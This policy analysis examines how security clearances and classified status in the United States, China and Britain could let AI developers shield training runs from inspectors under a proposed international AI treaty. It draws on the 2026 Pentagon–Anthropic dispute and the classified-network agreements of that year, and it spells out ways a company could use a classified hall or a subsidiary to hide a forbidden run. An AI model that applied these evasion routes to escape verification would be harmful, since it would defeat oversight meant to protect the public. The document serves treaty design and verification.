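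A classified system must also stay off the internet and the company's ordinary network. Staff bring data in through a controlled process, and someone must review whatever goes out. Engineers cannot log in from home to fix a failing run, and they cannot use their usual AI coding assistants unless the company installs copies inside the secure network. When a drive fails, the company generally has to destroy it instead of returning it under warranty.

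A developer can lose the ability to monitor and control its own model once the model runs on a government system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security users. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring tool gave them, and it could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested every new model before officials approved it for use. A laboratory that trained a model on its own classified cluster would keep more control, because its cleared staff would run the machines.

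### Visitors

The Code of Federal Regulations defines access to classified information as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" of it. A visitor who could read a secret on a screen therefore has access, even if they don't look. The rules also cover people who don't need classified information for their jobs, if the company cannot reasonably prevent them from seeing or hearing it. An electrician or chip technician working in a classified hall needs either a clearance or an escort who keeps the secrets out of sight.

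Before a classified visit, the company must confirm each visitor's identity, required clearance and need for the information. Foreign visitors generally have to apply through their governments. A Chinese treaty inspector would have almost no chance of approval.

An inspector could still make an unclassified visit under managed access if the company first covered screens and labels and put papers away. The inspector might then count racks of chips or read a power meter without learning what the chips were computing. The visitor rules would therefore make an inspection slower and narrower but would not prevent it.

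### The American inspector and the international one

The government's power to review cleared companies comes from section 117.7(h) of the NISPOM. Officials decide how often to visit and how much to examine based on risk, and they usually give notice. They may examine employees and every area under the company's control, and may open containers, but they are supposed to avoid needless intrusion into people's belongings. A company that refuses to take part cannot keep its clearance.

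Some people might argue that this power makes it pointless for a company to use secrecy to avoid international inspection, since it would then face a more intrusive American inspector. The table compares the American reviewer with the international inspector in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which is the strictest of the designs described earlier.

| | American security reviewer | International AI inspector |
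|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the company protect government secrets? | Is the company training a forbidden model? |
| Places | Every area the cleared company controls | Declared computing sites, and suspected sites if the executive council agrees |
| Timing | Recurring visits, some unannounced | Continuous monitoring, possibly by resident inspectors |
| Computers | Security plans, user accounts, connections and activity logs | Chip use, power use and network traffic |
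| Models | No routine need to study the weights or training methods | Training code and data under supervision, and copies of the model on request |
| Power over the work | Can recommend that officials suspend the clearance | Can withhold approval for a training run |
| Reports to | The US government | An international body led by the United States and China |

The American reviewer can enter more of the building and ask about employees' conduct, but the international inspector learns much more about the model. Most AI companies would probably find the international inspection worse, because a competitor would gain more from learning their methods than from learning who has keys to the server room.

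An honest company that fears for its trade secrets would therefore gain from replacing international inspection with American security reviews. The American officials would seldom need to read its code, and it would no longer have to show that code to inspectors from a rival country. A company that wanted to break the treaty would gain even more, because it could pass a review of its locks and visitor logs while carrying out a forbidden run.

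But the company could not hide the cluster from its own government. Officials would learn from its security plan how much hardware it had and roughly what the system was for. A government that took the treaty seriously could pass that information to its treaty office or have cleared experts check what the chips were doing. American inspection could then become a deterrent. Under the present rules, though, reviewers have no such task, and the government that receives their reports might want the run to continue.

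Other officials examine the models themselves. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The evaluators look for cybersecurity dangers and possible misuse, and they too report to the American government.

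The argument is stronger for a company that has more to fear from the US government than from foreign inspectors. Holding a clearance gives officials several ways to hurt the company. They can withdraw an employee's clearance or a computer's authorisation, and either could stop a classified run. They can also revoke the company's facility clearance, or they can invalidate it, which cuts off further classified information except what the company needs to finish essential contracts.

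Courts offer limited protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal appeals board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a worker a clearance. Since then, judges have generally been reluctant to second-guess such decisions, although they may still hear claims that officials violated someone's constitutional rights.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

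In 2026 the government turned against Anthropic, which it had cleared to Top Secret level. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified American networks, and that it had supported the military since June 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, DCSA gave the company its facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The agency's target for its own checks is 30 days, so this suggests that even a rich company with a willing customer can wait a long time. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

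Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide the model without restrictions.

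Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic (2026) challenged each designation in a different court.

In California, Anthropic won on most points. The judge blocked the government's actions in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no fair chance to respond and that the designation was arbitrary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The ruling covered the President's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company, and the designation under one of the laws. The Pentagon could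 still choose another supplier or end its contracts lawfully.

Anthropic has so far lost its challenge in Washington to the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April. The order, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), gives a refusal by Anthropic, rather than a breach of security, as the reason for the designation. On 25 September the court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the three judges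 dissented.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic remains excluded from defence contracts for now.

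### Contracts, clearance and the cost of dependence

Most of the harm to Anthropic came from government purchasing decisions, which the government could have made even if the company had no clearance. According to MeriTalk, the designation blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, secret or not. The President's order also applied to agencies such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had no evident need for a supplier with a Top Secret clearance. DCSA had granted the clearance while the disputed restrictions were already in force, and the California judge treated the clearance as evidence that the Pentagon had trusted the company.

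The financial damage is hard to measure. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. More than a hundred business customers asked about the dispute. Yet in March Anthropic's chief executive assured customers that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). The company had reason to stress the damage in court and to calm its customers. The California ruling prevented much of the harm, so the company's later growth does not show that the threat was empty.

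Some contractors may avoid Anthropic more widely than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company with many customers in the defence industry could therefore lose commercial sales over a dispute with the Pentagon.

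A company could still lose its clearance in such a dispute, because it is supposed to keep clearance only while it needs classified information. If officials cancel its classified contracts and no other agency wants its work, they can end the clearance without accusing the company of any security failure. This would be disastrous for a company that had put its main training run behind a security exclusion, because it could lose the right to use the classified model just as the government stopped shielding the site from inspectors.

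However, the government also has considerable power over AI companies that do no classified work. The Commerce Department's June order, which led Anthropic to take two models offline, did not depend on a defence contract or a clearance. Fortune (2026) counted it as the government's second blacklisting of the company that year. The Defense Production Act threat did not depend on a clearance either. C, the cost of classified status, should therefore include only the additional power that classified work gives officials.

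That additional power does not seem to have deterred other companies. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, but by early May seven other companies had signed agreements with the Pentagon for classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner. Those agreements also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, since Claude had been the only AI tool allowed in classified settings. A developer that the Pentagon can replace has good reason to fear losing its protection, especially if it has used that protection to hide something.

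## Keeping classified work in a separate part of the company

Nearly all the costs described so far fall on the people, rooms, computers and models that come into contact with secrets. A company with several thousand employees might need only a few dozen of them to work with secrets. The rest could keep working beside foreign colleagues, publishing papers and selling models abroad. This is the most serious objection to the claim that the costs of secrecy deter gaming. A company can lower C, the cost of classified status, by shrinking its classified part, but the benefit depends on how much of the company inspectors have to stay out of.

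### How a company keeps its clearance small

The most useful legal tool is a subsidiary. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials process a parent company and its subsidiary separately, so a laboratory can set up a subsidiary for defence work and seek a clearance only for that company. The subsidiary has its own senior manager and security officials, and the parent's chief executive may never have to fill in a questionnaire. Security reviews cover every area under the cleared contractor's control, so they should be limited to the subsidiary. A branch office works less well because it belongs to the same legal entity as the rest of the company, and the home office must hold a clearance as high as that of any branch.

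Officials can still decide that the parent needs a clearance, in which case it must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. To avoid this, the subsidiary's board can formally exclude the parent from classified information, just as it can exclude individual owners and executives. The board can also limit the exclusion to higher classification levels, such as Top Secret.

Officials have to agree to exclude the parent company, and they might hesitate if it is an AI company. An excluded parent must be unable to harm the classified work, but a parent that trains the model its subsidiary's contracts depend on could harm that work by delivering a bad model. Officials could therefore reasonably ask that some of the parent's managers get security clearances. They might also demand safeguards against foreign influence if the parent has foreign investors.

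A limited clearance for a single contract restricts what a company may see without saving it much work. It covers only the sponsoring agency's information, and the company must otherwise meet the usual requirements. Only a government agency can sponsor a limited clearance, whereas a cleared contractor can sponsor an ordinary one.

The rules let related companies share some costs. A corporate family can run one insider threat programme, and a parent and subsidiary at the same address can share security services if officials approve.

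A developer can sometimes avoid needing a clearance by selling its model to a cleared contractor that installs it. The developer needs a clearance only if its own staff must have access to classified information. But a company that holds the main contract must be cleared even if only its subcontractors will see anything classified.

### The classified-network agreements of 2026

AI companies already confine their classified work. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, which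 is why some accounts list seven companies.

The agreements cover two kinds of network. Impact Level 6 handles information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Impact Level 7 handles more tightly restricted data. The announcement is about deploying AI on these networks and does not mention training it there. The eight companies probably have different roles, since they include model developers, cloud companies and a chipmaker. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary between the Pentagon's systems.

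Anthropic's earlier arrangement is better documented because of its lawsuit. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude Gov as a family of models built with feedback from national security agencies. These models handle classified documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data better than Anthropic's ordinary models do. Other defence contractors helped put Claude on classified systems. In 2024 Anthropic also worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment.

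According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's only role in deployment was to provide the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. To improve a model after delivery, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement. This implies that Anthropic trained its models outside the classified networks, although the court did not say so. The company does not seem to have used a subsidiary, since the court describes the facility clearance as Anthropic's own. Evidently, a whole company can be cleared while most of its work stays unclassified.

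The Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests that these models are fairly easy to replace. An under secretary told Vincent and other reporters that roughly 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September, about six months after the order to remove Anthropic's models. He wanted several models available because the leading developer changes so often. The Pentagon would have struggled to switch so fast if its systems had depended closely on how Anthropic trained its models.

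None of the companies has said how many cleared employees it uses for this work. Anthropic's complaint says only that the staff who needed clearances had them. Since companies are not allowed to build up a reserve of cleared staff, the number should roughly match what the contract requires. Installing and supporting a finished model takes far fewer people than training one.

Classified work may be less separate from the rest of the company than this suggests. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The documents cover agreements to build prototypes that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. The companies agreed to join simulated exercises and give briefings, some of them classified. In return, the Pentagon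 could give them test data and briefings on military missions to inform how they developed and released their technology.

If that information were secret and reached the people who build the main models, classified work would be harder to keep separate, because officials might treat a model tuned on the information as classified. The company would then need to separate the researchers who advise the Pentagon from those who train commercial models, even though they may be the same people. The documents do not show that this has happened.

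### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the same day the government acted against Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, describes the deal in unusual detail for a public document. The models run only in data centres, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs its own safeguards around the model, including programs that check how people use it. Engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. In an update on 2 March, OpenAI added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

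Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company would keep control over which models it deployed and where. OpenAI therefore has to maintain safeguards on a classified system for as long as the deployment lasts, presumably with cleared staff. This is more work than Anthropic's arrangement required, since Anthropic delivered a model and could not alter it afterwards. OpenAI's contract also lets it send engineers to military commands, according to The Intercept.

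Even so, OpenAI's account includes no requirement to move its main training runs into a classified building, take foreign researchers off them or stop selling the resulting models. The account leaves out where the company trains its models and whose cloud hosts the classified versions. OpenAI was also defending a controversial deal, which Altman called "definitely rushed".

The signed contract raises some doubt about whether all the training stays outside. It has a heading for the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the government redacted the text beneath it, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Another document defined mission models as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this document was a draft and that the final contract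 omits the phrase.

Whatever the final wording, "refinement" may well mean that OpenAI trains some copies further for the Pentagon, perhaps on secret data. Adapting a model to a particular job usually takes much less computing than creating it. The training run that inspectors would most want to see is therefore probably still outside the classified system, even if some later training happens inside it.

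The 2026 agreements are good evidence that a large AI company can manage a small classified operation, since eight companies accepted one when there were no international inspections to avoid. But such an operation would hide very little from inspectors. If a treaty excluded only the Pentagon's classified networks, inspectors could still see how the companies trained their models, though not how the military used them.

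### A data centre with one classified hall

The answer changes if an exclusion from inspection covers more than the secret work. Suppose a company owns a campus of four identical data centre buildings, each with ten halls of chips. One hall in the first building runs a job for an intelligence agency. The company has put alarms on that hall, cut it off from the ordinary network and found cleared technicians to maintain it. An uncleared team that includes many foreigners is training the company's next commercial model in the building's other nine halls. The other three buildings run existing models for customers.

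Classified work takes up one of the campus's forty halls, or 2.5 per cent of its computing, but the share shielded from inspection depends on where officials draw the boundary around that work.

| What the exclusion covers | What inspectors can still examine | Shielded share of the campus |
|---|---|---|
| The classified information | The other 39 halls, and the number of chips in the classified one | At most 2.5 per cent |
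| The classified hall | The other 39 halls | 2.5 per cent |
| The building | The three buildings that serve customers | 25 per cent |
| The campus | Nothing on the site | 100 per cent |

The company's costs are the same in every row because it has the same alarmed hall and cleared technicians. Under the two narrowest exclusions, the protection covers only the place where the company bears those costs, so it gains almost nothing. Under an exclusion for the building, the company hides its main training run while keeping its foreign staff and its freedom to sell the model. That exclusion puts a quarter of the campus off limits to inspectors, including nearly everything they would come to see.

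Officials could have honest reasons to close the whole building to inspectors. The ten halls may share a power supply, a cooling plant, a loading dock and a control room. Readings from the shared power supply could reveal when the classified job was running, and deliveries at the dock could show how fast the agency was adding hardware. The Pentagon's nuclear inspection procedure already allows such a closure where managed access would not protect the secret.

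A company that wanted a wide exclusion from inspection would therefore put the classified hall in its main training building and have the two share as much equipment as the rules allowed. An honest company might do the same to save on construction, so the layout would not prove that a company was trying to avoid inspection. But a treaty office could ask why the classified work had to go beside the developer's largest cluster, since agencies usually have somewhere else to put it. Amazon, for example, has run a separate cloud for Top Secret work since 2014.

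An exclusion that covered everything a cleared company owned would be even easier to exploit. A parent company could transfer its whole campus to a cleared subsidiary. The clearance would allow the subsidiary to hold secrets but would not make all its computers classified, so the parent's uncleared staff could keep using the unclassified ones as customers.

A company could use its classified hall to keep inspectors away from unclassified work, but too many people would know what it was hiding. Unlike the technicians in the hall, the hundreds of people on the main training run have not promised the government to keep its secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective ways of checking many kinds of claim about AI development. A company hiding a forbidden run would have to trust every member of the training team, including foreigners who might later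 go home. It could try to have the run classified to bind them to secrecy, but it would then lose the foreigners and its freedom to sell the model.

This weakness matters much less to an honest company that wants only to protect its trade secrets. Its staff have no violation to report, and ordinary employment contracts already forbid them to reveal its methods. With one classified hall and a generous exclusion from inspection, such a company would gain more than it gave up.

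Keeping classified work in a separate part of the company also does little to limit the government's power over the company. In the dispute with Anthropic, officials targeted its commercial business as well as its classified contracts.

### Keeping AI clusters away from secret sites

Negotiators could avoid most of these problems by banning mixed sites. A treaty could require every large AI cluster to be in a declared facility that does no classified work and is not on or beside a military base. Governments would keep their secret AI work in separate facilities. The classified and shielded shares would then be nearly equal, and a company could not shield a commercial training run from inspection by renting one hall to an intelligence agency.

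Existing proposals would partly achieve this separation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put all but the smallest clusters in declared facilities open to inspection. Scher and Thiergart favour concentrating AI chips in fewer places, mainly because a treaty would then need the cooperation of fewer governments. Concentration would also make it easier to keep commercial chips apart from military ones.

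American policy has been moving in the opposite direction. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which both support the nuclear weapons programme. That October the Air Force offered companies land on five of its bases for the same purpose. The government wanted to build quickly on land it already owned, not to evade inspection, since no inspection regime existed. But if companies build there, large commercial clusters will be inside some of the country's most sensitive sites, and officials will have a ready argument for keeping out inspectors under a later treaty.

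Moving a large cluster would be slow and expensive, so a separation rule would work best if governments adopted it before companies built their clusters. Armed forces might resist the rule because they benefit from renting commercial computing when they need it, and in a crisis they might want to take over chips that had been serving civilians. A strict rule would make them pay for capacity that sat idle much of the time.

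Separation would also leave the secret facilities uninspected. A government could hire an AI company to carry out a forbidden training run in one of them. The company would face the full costs of secrecy, because its training team, methods and model would all be inside the classified system. Those costs might well deter a company acting on its own, but a government that wanted the model could pay most of them.

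### Inspecting the rest of a mixed site

Where separation is impractical, inspectors could still check most of a mixed site under managed access. In the example above, the company would close the classified hall before the visit and cover anything outside it that revealed what the agency was doing. Inspectors would follow an agreed route through the other nine halls and check the number of chips against the company's declaration. They could leave cameras at the exits, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for data centres in general, and another at the door of the classified hall to see whether anyone moved chips into it. The classified hall would need its own power supply and network connection, so that inspectors could examine the shared equipment without learning about the classified work.

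Inspectors would still be unable to see what happened in the classified hall. They could allow for this by assuming that every chip in it was training a forbidden model all the time. This approach suits a method described by Scher and Thiergart, in which a data centre accounts for what its chips have been doing and inspectors assess whether the remaining unverified chip time is enough for a violation.

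Whether inspectors could tolerate an excluded hall depends heavily on the treaty's limit on computation. If the hall held 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in about six days. Excluding the hall would then leave a dangerous gap, even if the exclusion covered nothing else. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the same chips would need about nineteen months to reach it, and inspectors could reasonably tolerate the hall as long as it didn't grow and wasn't used together with other hidden clusters. Scher and Thiergart warn that many groups of about 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors would have to count the chips in all of a country's excluded halls together.

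Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from other work by measuring the hall's power use from outside if a state were trying to disguise the training. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything outside the group. The slow link could carry a model's answers to its users, but not the much larger flow of data that groups of chips must exchange to train a model together. Setting up and monitoring the limit would require physical access, though inspectors would not have to see any code.

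This limit would suit classified work that consists mainly of running finished models, as the 2026 agreements appear to. Inspectors could check the connections before any secrets entered the hall, then watch the door for new equipment. But they could not easily confirm later that nobody had rewired the chips inside. A single group of 128 chips could also reach 10²⁴ operations by itself in about seven and a half months, at the same speed as before. The Pentagon might refuse the limit because it would hamper large-scale refinement of models on secret data, which may be part of what it is buying from OpenAI.

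## How the costs differ outside the United States

The costs described so far come from American rules, but an AI agreement would bind other countries too. If secrecy cost Chinese developers much less than American ones, those costs would do less to deter Chinese companies from using secrecy to escape inspection. The deterrent would then protect China more than it protected the United States.

China and the United Kingdom are useful test cases because they differ so much. Chinese developers probably employ few foreigners, and their government can direct their work. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner and recruits worldwide.

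### What China can classify

China's state secrets law, revised in February 2024, can cover information about science and technology or economic development, as well as defence and diplomacy, if disclosure could harm the country's security or interests (NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). The law firm WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the original, broad definition. Officials publish the detailed lists of secret matters only within "relevant" circles, so a foreign negotiator may be unable to find out whether AI training methods are on one.

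China's state secrets law does not require the government to own information or to have paid for it before classifying it. A Chinese official might therefore be able to classify a model that a company trained with its own money, which an American official generally cannot do. The law also requires organisations to guard data that become secret only when combined. On a broad reading, that could cover a large training set of individually harmless documents.

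In China, central and provincial bodies can classify information at any of the three levels and can authorise other organisations to do so. The national secrecy bureau's 2014 interim rules (国家保密局, *国家秘密定密管理暂行规定*) allowed organisations to apply for this authority, and one that carried out secret research could receive it for specific matters. New rules replaced these in May 2025, but the 2024 law still allows such authorisations. A Chinese developer with a state research project might therefore be authorised to classify some of its own work, which an American contractor cannot do.

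The Chinese rules contain safeguards against excessive secrecy. 国家保密局's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025) requires organisations to classify as little as possible, and precisely. The law requires them to review their secrets every year and normally limits secrecy to 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the level of classification. But a treaty inspector would have no obvious way to enforce these rules.

In China, the national or provincial secrecy authorities decide whether something is secret when people are unsure. If an inspector asked an engineer about a training run, the engineer could reply that the authorities had to decide first whether the information was secret. The company might not need classified status for its engineer to give that answer, because the law obliges every company and citizen to protect state secrets. Scher and Thiergart consider staff interviews a promising way to check compliance,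 but inspectors would probably learn much less from them in China than in the United States.

### The Chinese secrecy qualification

In China, a company that does secret weapons research or production, or builds classified computer systems, must pass a government review and obtain a secrecy qualification, roughly equivalent to an American facility clearance. The state body that commissions the work must sign a secrecy agreement with the company, and officials must inspect any computer system before it handles secrets. Companies may need other permits too. *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, a 2014 document translated by CSET, describes several that private companies need for military contracts, depending on how secret the work is.

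Foreign investors may be a bigger obstacle to classified work in China than in the United States. A Chongqing government form, *保密资质变更事前报告表*, requires companies with a secrecy qualification to report changes of ownership in advance. They must state how much foreign investors will ultimately own and declare that Chinese interests control both the company and all its shareholders. This suggests that Chinese officials would not accept the kind of board resolution that might satisfy American officials about Anthropic's foreign shareholders, although the form is not specific to weapons work. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, should find these requirements easier to meet than Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Alibaba would probably have to put its classified work in a separate, Chinese-owned company.

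Secret work does not stop a company from raising money in China. *涉军企业系列解读*, by 李, 张 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, describes how military suppliers list their shares on mainland exchanges. Reviewers look closely at these companies' permits, disclosures and use of tax breaks for military products. The tax breaks would offset some of the cost of secrecy.

### Chinese staff and state control

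Employees in classified posts in China need official permission to leave the country. For a period after they quit, the rules also restrict their foreign travel and the new jobs they can take. Researchers who want to attend conferences or later work abroad would have good reason to avoid such posts.

However, some leading AI researchers in China already need permission to travel. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had to get approval for trips abroad, according to a Taiwanese news report, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The government had begun to require the same of some executives' spouses and children. Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources, said the measures were not a total ban, but its sources expected them to cover more people. These researchers would therefore lose little freedom to travel if they moved to classified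 work.

The legal basis for these controls is unclear. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) treats the exit rules that took effect on 15 September as a basis for tighter control. But Han Kun (2026) reads the relevant article of those rules as covering only citizens who have broken rules such as those on technology exports, and says officials may not keep people in China solely because of their job or employer. The approvals Bloomberg described therefore seem to rest on some other power or on informal pressure.

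The law leaves foreign employees' access to secrets to separate rules rather than banning it outright. The 2010 version explicitly required approval from a national or provincial department. Even a complete ban would do little harm to most Chinese developers. Much of the country's elite AI talent developed inside its own technology giants and start-ups, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

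Chinese researchers who have returned from abroad could be a greater loss. 国务院学位委员会、教育部、国家保密局's *涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理办法* (2016) governs graduate students in secret research, and it groups those with permanent residence abroad with those who lack Chinese nationality. If officials treated company staff similarly, a returning researcher who had kept an American green card might have to choose between the card and the project.

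The authorities can also read the files of companies that hold secrets, question their staff, take custody of equipment and, if they find a risk of leaks, order a company to stop using a site. Such powers might give an American developer a reason to stay out of secret work, but a Chinese developer gains less independence by staying out. For example, Beijing made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, according to the same InternetUA summary, and there is no sign that officials had to classify anything to do so. Since C should include only the extra cost of classified status, state control adds much less to it in China.

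### British clearance

In Britain a company needs a facility security clearance to keep material classified Secret or above on its own premises. The clearance covers one site, so a large company may need several, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024). An AI company could therefore get clearance for one office without clearing its other sites or setting up a subsidiary.

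A company cannot apply for its own clearance, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* describes as "not available on request". A British government body or an already cleared contractor usually sponsors the company, but NATO or an allied government can too. The process is easier for newcomers than the American one that MITRE studied. Companies can bid for secret contracts without a clearance, and officials must not favour bidders who already have one. The clearance is free, but the company pays for any changes to its buildings and systems.

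At least half the directors must be British nationals who live in the United Kingdom, and the ministry may require a majority if the site will hold a lot of classified material. A foreign-owned company can meet this rule through a British management board, so Google DeepMind would not have to replace the directors of its American parent. The director responsible for security and the main security managers must also be British and hold personal clearances. Dual nationals can usually qualify.

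In the United Kingdom, a cleared company must report any purchase that would bring a foreign investor's shareholding to 5 per cent or more. Clearance also brings the company under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers review and block investments. The Act already covers many AI developers, so this second requirement would add little to their costs.

### Foreign staff in a British laboratory

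The biggest difference from the American rules is that foreigners can often get a British clearance. The government's guidance *Vetting explained* says that "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days". *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, from Security Cleared Jobs, says that applicants for Security Check, the vetting that gives regular access to Secret material, normally need five years' residence but not British citizenship. Security Cleared Jobs is a recruitment site, but its account fits the official guidance.

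Suppose 200 people work on a London laboratory's main training run and 120 of them are not British. An American-style citizenship rule would remove all 120. Under the British rules, only people who already held a clearance could work on the run once it became classified. But if 70 of the 120 had lived in Britain for five years, they could apply for clearance and rejoin the run once cleared. Many of the other 50 would have to wait a few years to apply.

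The real loss could be greater. Vetting officers consider ties to countries with which Britain has difficult relations, so a Chinese researcher might well be refused even after ten years in London. Some secrets are restricted to British nationals, and regular access to Top Secret material requires deeper vetting and normally a longer period of residence. The newest recruits from abroad would have to wait longest, and they may also be the ones the laboratory most wanted for the run.

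In the UK, an AI company could not get its staff vetted early as a precaution. The Ministry of Defence's *IPSA Policy* (2021), which governs companies that sponsor their own employees for vetting, requires a company to already have a defence contract or subcontract. As in the United States, a company that wanted to use secrecy to avoid inspectors would need a government customer first.

### International inspectors at British sites

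British companies cleared for classified work are still subject to international inspection. The Ministry of Defence's guidance explains how they should prepare for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which can take place in any building in the country. It also covers inspections under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, although NATO members suspended that treaty in 2023. Under that treaty, inspectors looking for tanks and aircraft could arrive with as little as five hours' notice and stay for eight hours. Companies were to protect their secrets through managed access and to assume that at least one of the visitors was an intelligence officer.

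If managed access could not protect a secret, the company could declare a room or building a "sensitive point" and justify this to the government's escort team. It could not do this if another safeguard would work, or for reasons of "purely commercial sensitivity". The ban on commercial reasons addresses gaming directly, because an honest company would mainly want to protect its trade secrets. Its effectiveness depends on how well the escort team can recognise a commercial motive behind a security argument, but the American nuclear procedure seems to have no equally clear rule.

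If Britain applied the same approach to AI, a laboratory would gain very little by putting one secret project beside its main cluster. Outsiders might still struggle to monitor the practice, because the ministry forbids companies to advertise that they hold a clearance. Nobody outside the government and the cleared contractors could easily count the AI laboratories that had one.

### Unequal protection

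| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | An agency or cleared contractor sponsors the company | A state body commissions the work, and may let the company classify parts of it | A British agency, cleared contractor, ally or NATO sponsors the site |
| Foreign staff | The rules exclude nearly all of them | They need special approval, but most developers have few to lose | Many can apply after about five years' residence |
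| Publication and sales | An agency must approve releases about the contract | The company must check for secrets before it publishes | The company must consult the contracting authority if a release might reveal secret work |
| State control | Officials can review the company and withdraw its clearance | Officials can take equipment and shut sites, and already direct companies in other ways | Officials visit every year or two and can withdraw the clearance |

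Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that lets each exclude sites connected with secret work. The negotiators leave the exclusion broad because they expect the costs of secrecy to discourage companies from using it. An American developer that classified its main training run would lose all its foreign engineers, while a Chinese developer might lose a handful of people. American inspectors could then be shut out of more large clusters in China than Chinese inspectors would be in the United States, even though the treaty terms were the same. Washington might respond by excluding more of its own sites, and each side would then see less of what the other was doing.

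China could make the opposite complaint, that American developers can easily find willing sponsors for classified work, since eight American companies already have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The gap in costs between Chinese and American companies is also smaller when the Chinese company has many foreign shareholders.

More fundamentally, the cost to the company may not determine whether work is classified in China. An American developer can usually turn down a secret contract that would ruin its business. If the Chinese government wanted to hide a training run, it could press a company to accept secrecy however much the company would lose. That would be cheating by a state rather than gaming by a company, but inspectors would be denied access in both cases.

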